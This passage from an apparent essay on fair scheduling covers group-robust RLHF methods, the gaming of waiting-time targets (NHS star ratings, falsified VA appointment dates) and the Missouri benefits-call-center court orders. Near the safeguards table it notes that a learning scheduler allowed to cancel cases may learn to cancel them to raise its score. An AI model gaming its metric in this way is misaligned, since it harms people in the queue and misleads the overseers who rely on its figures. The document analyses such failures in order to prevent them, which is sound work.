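Both methods that learned a single mix for everyone raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-off group would have done better with coffee served at random. Nash learning came last here, even though it has the best possible guarantee for the average.

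The experiment did not test the form of RLHF that Oko and colleagues analyze. Its findings are compatible with theirs, because a method can be nearly optimal on average and still leave a group worse off than no training at all. The researchers also chose the groups by judgment after seeing some of the data, which may have favored groups with distinctive tastes. A second study used ratings that a language model generated for six answers to a question. GLHF again did best, at 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random serving, which did worst partly because two of the answers were wrong.

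GLHF requires data on each person's groups both in training and in use, which raises the same objections as recording race to schedule appointments. It also relies on every group being able to come close to its own best result. That is possible with answers, because giving one group the answer it likes takes nothing from anyone else, but not in a queue, where each group's best result is to go first. Maximizing the worst-off group's result is therefore a more useful aim for waits.

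### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF learns a reward model for each group of raters, then trains the language model to maximize the lowest expected reward among the groups, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A single reward generally can't express this objective, by Skalse and Abate's theorem, so the groups' scores have to stay separate until training.

The method has trouble when the worst-off group is small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, reran an earlier experiment in which a majority of raters preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. As the minority's share of the raters fell, the trained model's reviews suited the minority less. The minority came close to parity only once it made up about 20 percent of the raters.

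The reward model is the cause, since the objective already gives the worst-off group priority. The error in a group's estimated reward shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If a group supplies 200 of 10,000 comparisons, its error is about seven times what the full set would give. Training then optimizes for a poor estimate of what the group wants. GLHF's guarantee also weakens for small groups, and a group with 1 percent of the population needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one with 10 percent.

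Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the error by assuming that groups share some underlying traits, such as a preference for accuracy, but weight them differently. Their method learns the traits from everyone's comparisons, so a small group's data are needed only to estimate its weights. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this raised win rates by up to 20 percent compared with MaxMin-RLHF. The gain depends on the groups sharing traits, because a group with nothing in common with the others can't benefit from their data.

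A different objection is that the worst-off group's score may not show how much that group's outcome could improve. Brodkey and colleagues discuss a related method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, which minimizes the largest training error of any group. A group with inconsistent preferences will have a large error under any model, so the method can keep prioritizing it while another group, with a smaller error, remains far from the best it could have. The same thing can happen in a queue if one group has long cases that no order of service can finish quickly. A designer can avoid this by comparing each group's wait with the shortest it could get if every other group stayed within its own limit.

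A scheduler that learns delay weights from its own records will also have the least data on its smallest groups. If only 50 people a year use an interpreter, the office has little evidence of how much delay harms them, and a learned weight could be far too low by chance. Using estimates from similar groups can help, and so can a minimum weight or a maximum wait that does not depend on the learned estimate.

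## Stopping a system from meeting its target by dropping or relabelling cases

Any criterion for waits depends on an accurate count of cases and an accurate start time for each. Percentile targets are especially easy to evade. Once a case has passed the limit, serving it can't raise the share served on time, so a system that maximizes that share will leave the case waiting or, if it can, remove it.

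### One slot, two cases

Suppose an office aims to see people within 30 days and has two appointments, one today and one in ten days. One person has already waited 25 days and another 60. The worst-share average covers the slowest half, so here it equals the longer of the two waits.

| Choice | Waits in days | Share within 30 days | Worst-share average | Worst-share average if a removal counts as 365 days |
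|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-time case first | 25 and 70 | 50% | 70 | 70 |
| Late case first | 35 and 60 | 0% | 60 | 60 |
| Serve the on-time case, remove the late one | 25 | 100% | 25 | 365 |

The two people's combined wait is 95 days whichever goes first, but the percentile target favors the on-time case. In ten days another case may be close to its limit, and the late case will then be passed over again.

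The worst-share average favors the late case only while that case stays in the records. If removed cases drop out of the calculation, removing a late case improves both measures. The office could count a removal as a missed target, which would lower the 100 percent in the last row to 50. It would then gain nothing by removing the late case but still have no reason to serve it. Only the last measure in the table makes serving the late case the best choice.

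The penalty for removing a case has to exceed any wait the office might otherwise record. If a removal counts as a 100-day wait, the system scores better by cancelling a case than by letting it reach 150 days. In the New York tree simulation, which used a 100-day penalty, the policies dropped many low-priority requests. A safer rule keeps counting the wait until the person gets service or confirms that they no longer need it. This rule also avoids recording a year's wait against the office for someone who has recovered or moved away.

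A percentile target can fail people even if nobody removes a case. Milner and Olsen (2008), in *Service-Level Agreements in Call Centers*, studied a call center that gave priority to customers with a contract only in quiet hours, when priority helped them least. Their model shows that this is rational when the contract sets a percentile target. Suppose the contract promises that the center will answer 90 percent of 1,000 weekly calls within a minute, and 100 of those calls come at the busiest times. The center can meet the target by answering the other 900 promptly, however long the 100 wait. Contract customers can even get poorer service than they would without a contract, according to WashU's *Some phone agreements have a catch* (2005). A separate target for busy hours would close this particular gap.

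### English hospital targets

From 2001, the National Health Service (NHS) in England published yearly star ratings of its hospitals and ambulance services. The ratings depended most on a few key targets, including waiting times, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) collected the evidence on the effects of this system in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

The reported gains were large. In 2002, 23 percent of emergency department patients stayed more than four hours. By the spring of 2004, only 5.3 percent did, although more people were coming. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited over a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 percent of people on the list, respectively, had waited that long.

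Some organisations also found ways to meet the targets without helping patients sooner.

| Target | What some organisations did |
|---|---|
| Reach life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Changed recorded times of just over 8 minutes to just under |
| Finish with emergency patients within 4 hours | Kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time |
| Admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours | Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds |
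| See new outpatients within a set time | Cancelled or delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target |
| Offer a family doctor's appointment within 48 hours | Refused to book appointments further ahead |

A regulator found evidence of altered response times in a third of ambulance services. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. One hospital saw new eye patients on time by postponing follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Some ambulance services classed fewer than 10 percent of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50 percent, a range that differences between patients can hardly explain.

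Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96 percent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had. Faulty memory may explain part of the gap.

Later research suggests that at least some of the gain was real. The rule first required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours, and later 95 percent, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the cluster of patients who left just before the limit to estimate that the rule shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and reduced mortality by 14 percent. Deaths are a useful check because a hospital can't lower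 them by changing recorded times.

Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, so the shorter stays may not explain the whole effect. In an earlier version of the study, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) compared patients of different severity and hospitals with different levels of crowding. They found strong but indirect evidence that shorter waits saved lives and that extra admissions did not. They judged the policy cost-effective even though it distorted medical decisions.

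The target is still flawed despite these benefits, because harm keeps growing after four hours. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes an estimate of one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission took six to eight hours. Once a patient has passed the four-hour limit, a hospital gets no credit for preventing further delay. Performance against the target has declined steadily in recent years, so more patients now exceed the limit. A hospital could account for them by also reporting the average stay of the tenth of patients who stay longest.

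### Cleaning a waiting list

England's standard for planned hospital care is that 92 percent of people on the waiting list should have waited less than 18 weeks. The government has pledged to meet it again by July 2029, and the Health Foundation asks in *Two years down, three to go* (2026) whether progress is stalling.

This standard counts people who are still waiting instead of people who have finished, which changes the hospital's incentive. Suppose 65 of 100 people on a list have waited less than 18 weeks. If the hospital treats one of them, the share under 18 weeks falls to 64.6 percent. If it treats one of the other 35, the share rises to 65.7 percent. The hospital therefore has a reason to treat late cases, but it gets the same credit for treating someone at 19 weeks as someone at 90. It can also raise the share to 72 percent by removing ten late cases from the list without treating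 anyone.

Some removals are correct. Lists contain duplicates, people who have been treated elsewhere and people who have died, and keeping these entries wastes appointments. The total number removed doesn't show how many were removed by mistake.

*Stop list GP cleansing until impact is independently reviewed, say doctors* (Pye, 2026) reports that NHS England has removed nearly 830,000 people from family doctors' lists since November 2025 in a search for "ghost patients" who may have moved away. These are registration lists, not waiting lists, but someone who loses their place has to register again before asking for routine care. The Doctors' Association UK (DAUK) supports accurate lists but wants a pause. It points out in *Doctors and patients urged to sign open letter over ‘ghost patient’ removals* (2026) that a person who hasn't seen a doctor for years may simply be healthy. DAUK wants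 NHS England to publish how it identifies people and how often it removes genuine patients, and to let family doctors object before anyone is removed. Until an error rate is public, neither NHS England nor DAUK can show whether the removals are mainly tidying records or cutting people off.

### False dates at veterans' hospitals

In 2014, the US Department of Veterans Affairs aimed to give patients an appointment within 14 days and included that goal in staff performance contracts. It measured the wait from the date the patient wanted to be seen, which a scheduler entered. If a veteran called on March 1 and the next free appointment was on June 1, the scheduler could record June 1 as the desired date. The recorded wait would then be zero days instead of 92.

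The VA inspector general's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) found this practice and others at the Phoenix hospital system. Of 79 employees involved in scheduling, 30 said they had entered wrong dates that produced false zero-day waits. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits over 14 days, or been instructed to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date. Another 28 described staff keeping printed lists of patients in their desks for days or weeks before entering anyone into the system. About 1,400 veterans were on the official electronic waiting list, and more than 3,500 others were waiting but not on it.

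The false dates made the average wait look much shorter. Nonprofit Quarterly quotes the inspectors' interim report on a sample of 226 first appointments in primary care. The department's data showed an average wait of 24 days, with 43 percent of patients waiting longer than the 14-day limit. The inspectors found an average of 115 days, with 84 percent over the limit.

News coverage focused on an allegation that 40 veterans had died while waiting. The inspectors identified 40 patients who died while on the electronic list, but that doesn't show that waiting caused their deaths. They examined the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not conclude that the lack of timely care caused those six deaths.

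Unlike in the English case, the inspectors found the Phoenix director's claims of improvement inaccurate or unsupported. They also confirmed that staff elsewhere in the veterans' health system had manipulated waiting times. The acting secretary removed the 14-day goal from performance contracts.

Audits caught scheduling problems at the veterans' hospitals in Tucson and Phoenix, but nobody with authority made the hospitals fix them. Regional reviewers made an unannounced visit to the Tucson hospital in 2010 and concluded that its scheduling practices misrepresented performance on some measures, according to VA OIG (2016). Two regional reports, in 2012 and 2013, found that Phoenix was breaking scheduling policy. In May 2013, a senior official waived the yearly requirement for hospital directors to certify that they followed the policy.

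### Safeguards and what each one catches

| Safeguard | Failure it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paired metrics, such as on-time share and dropout share | A queue that gets shorter because people can't join it | Anything outside the pair can still get worse |
| Priority that rises with age | Late cases that never reach the front | Fails if someone can reset the start date |
| Limits on removals | Cases closed because of the organisation's own delay | Obsolete cases stay on the list longer |
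| Outside audits of raw records | Altered times and unofficial lists | Misses requests that nobody recorded |
| Random case reviews | Wrong closures that look correct in the data | Small samples miss rare errors |
| A human route for stuck cases | Cases that fit no rule | Favors people who know it exists |
| Advance notice of expected waits | Cases the system has lost or dropped without telling anyone | A long estimate may put people off |

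A case's priority has to keep rising for as long as it waits. In the veterans' claims queue, priority did not rise with age between day 126 and day 364. If urgent cases get only a fixed head start, like the boost for paid requests, new arrivals can't keep overtaking an old case.

A rule on removals should list the acceptable reasons, such as completed service, the person's own confirmation, or several failed attempts to reach them by different means. The list should not include the end of the working day, which led the Social Security Administration to cancel callbacks, or a document the office has received but not processed, which led to removals in Indiana. If the organisation removes someone by mistake, it should restore their original start date. Otherwise the person goes to the back of the queue and the organisation's figures improve because of its own error.

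The power to close cases or change dates should also belong to someone who is not judged on the waiting figures. This matters as much for software as for clerks. If a learning scheduler can cancel cases and doing so raises its score, training may well lead it to cancel them, even if nobody intends to deceive. The simplest protection is not to let it cancel cases.

Auditors should sample removed cases separately. Suppose a service closes 10,000 cases a year, 500 of them by removal, and 50 of those removals are wrong. A random sample of 150 closed cases would contain no wrongful removals almost half the time, while a random sample of 150 removals would contain about 15.

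An auditor can use a cluster of cases just inside the limit to decide where to look, but the cluster doesn't prove cheating. Ambulance records had a spike just below eight minutes, apparently because staff had altered times. Emergency departments also had a peak at four hours, but research on mortality suggests that many patients really did leave sooner. The auditor has to compare the reported time with a record the organisation can't easily edit, such as a telephone log, or ask the patients.

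Bevan and Hood recommend making checks somewhat unpredictable, because managers who know exactly how and when they will be measured can prepare. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the location but not whether the camera is working. The limit should stay public, because people in a queue need to know what the organisation has promised them. Auditors can choose the cases and dates to check at random, then publish those choices afterwards. Bevan and Hood also favour in-person visits, citing research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia which found that inspectors rarely leave without a useful tip from staff.

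### An order for Missouri's food-benefit call center

A Missouri court tried to combine several of these safeguards. The state automatically denied food benefits to applicants who had not finished the required interview within 30 days, even if they had been calling the whole time. Because an application becomes overdue at 30 days, these denials also closed cases just before they would have counted as late.

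One applicant, Mary Holmes, called at least eleven times in a month and held for over two hours on many of those calls without reaching anyone, according to the later appeal ruling (Shepherd, 2026, *Holmes v. Bax*). The state denied her application in February 2022 and approved her in March 2023, after she had sued.

In May 2024, a federal district judge ruled for the applicants, writing that such denials reflected "the inadequacies of [the Department of Social Services'] process" and not applicants' eligibility (KCUR, 2024). Little had changed by March 2025, when callers to the interview line waited 50 minutes on average and the longest wait was over six hours. The system deflected about 50,000 calls from the queue, and almost 16,000 callers hung up after waiting 37 minutes on average.

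The US District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Order* (2025) set two benchmarks. The state had to answer 90 percent of callers within 20 minutes, and it could reject no more than 20 percent of applications because of a missed interview. With only the first benchmark, the state could have complied by deflecting more calls. The second makes that harder, because people who can't get through miss their interviews.

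The order also limited removals directly. The state could not deny someone for a missed interview if the system had deflected them more than once, or if they had twice held for over 15 minutes. It had to let callers book an appointment if the system deflected them or they had held for more than 20 minutes. Before calling an applicant for an interview, the state had to text them that the call would come within the next day.

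One of the benchmarks, the 20 percent cap, may have been weaker than it looked. The order gives 48 percent as the share of applications rejected solely for a missed interview. But KCUR had reported that missed interviews caused around half of all *denials*, and the state's monthly reports to the court also had to give a percentage of denials. If the 48 percent is a share of denials, and the state denied 40 percent of applications, missed interviews would account for only 19 percent of applications, and the state would already have met the cap. Anyone writing a paired metric should state both denominators and calculate the current value before choosing the limit.

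### What the law requires

The Missouri benchmarks are no longer in force. In August 2026, a federal appeals court vacated the statewide order and sent the case back. Judge Shepherd wrote that the lower court had failed to consider whether the applicants had another adequate legal remedy. He also found the order too broad because it changed the program for every applicant in the state, not only for those who had sued.

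The appeals court also held that individuals can't sue under the parts of the food-benefit law that require "timely, accurate, and fair service". But it upheld the claims of Holmes and another applicant under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, because the state had denied them food assistance without giving them meaningful access to its interview procedure, and a hearing after the denial was not enough. The court also upheld a disability discrimination claim by a man with epilepsy who asked for help with his forms and received none. People in that court's region can still challenge a wrongful removal, but they may not be able to enforce a general standard for waits.

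A federal court in Alaska reached a similar result in May 2026. The court acknowledged that the state's delays broke the law but found that applicants had no power to enforce it, according to *Advocates Appeal in Alaska SNAP Delay Lawsuit* (Fowler, 2026), a press release from the applicants' lawyers. From October 2025 to March 2026, Alaska processed 46 percent of ordinary applications and 25 percent of urgent ones on time, while the federal government considers 95 percent acceptable. The lawyers appealed in September. Alaska is in a different federal circuit from Missouri, so the appeal could end differently.

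Laws on AI address the problem by regulating the software. The European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system that evaluates emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatching emergency services or triages emergency patients. It also covers systems that public authorities use to determine eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The duties for these uses include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Act explicitly mentions priority for emergencies, but for benefits it refers to decisions about eligibility and entitlement. A program that only chooses which claim a caseworker opens next might therefore fall outside the Act, even though a long delay can do as much harm as a refusal.

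An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. The definition might not cover a scheduler that affects only the order of cases, and the memorandum does not bind state agencies such as Missouri's.

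Neither the AI Act nor the memorandum specifically requires an organisation to report waits by group. The Missouri court required monthly figures for the shortest, longest and average waits, broken down by phone line but not by race, language or disability. The state also had to report how many applicants asked for help because of a disability, but that number would not show whether they waited longer than other applicants.
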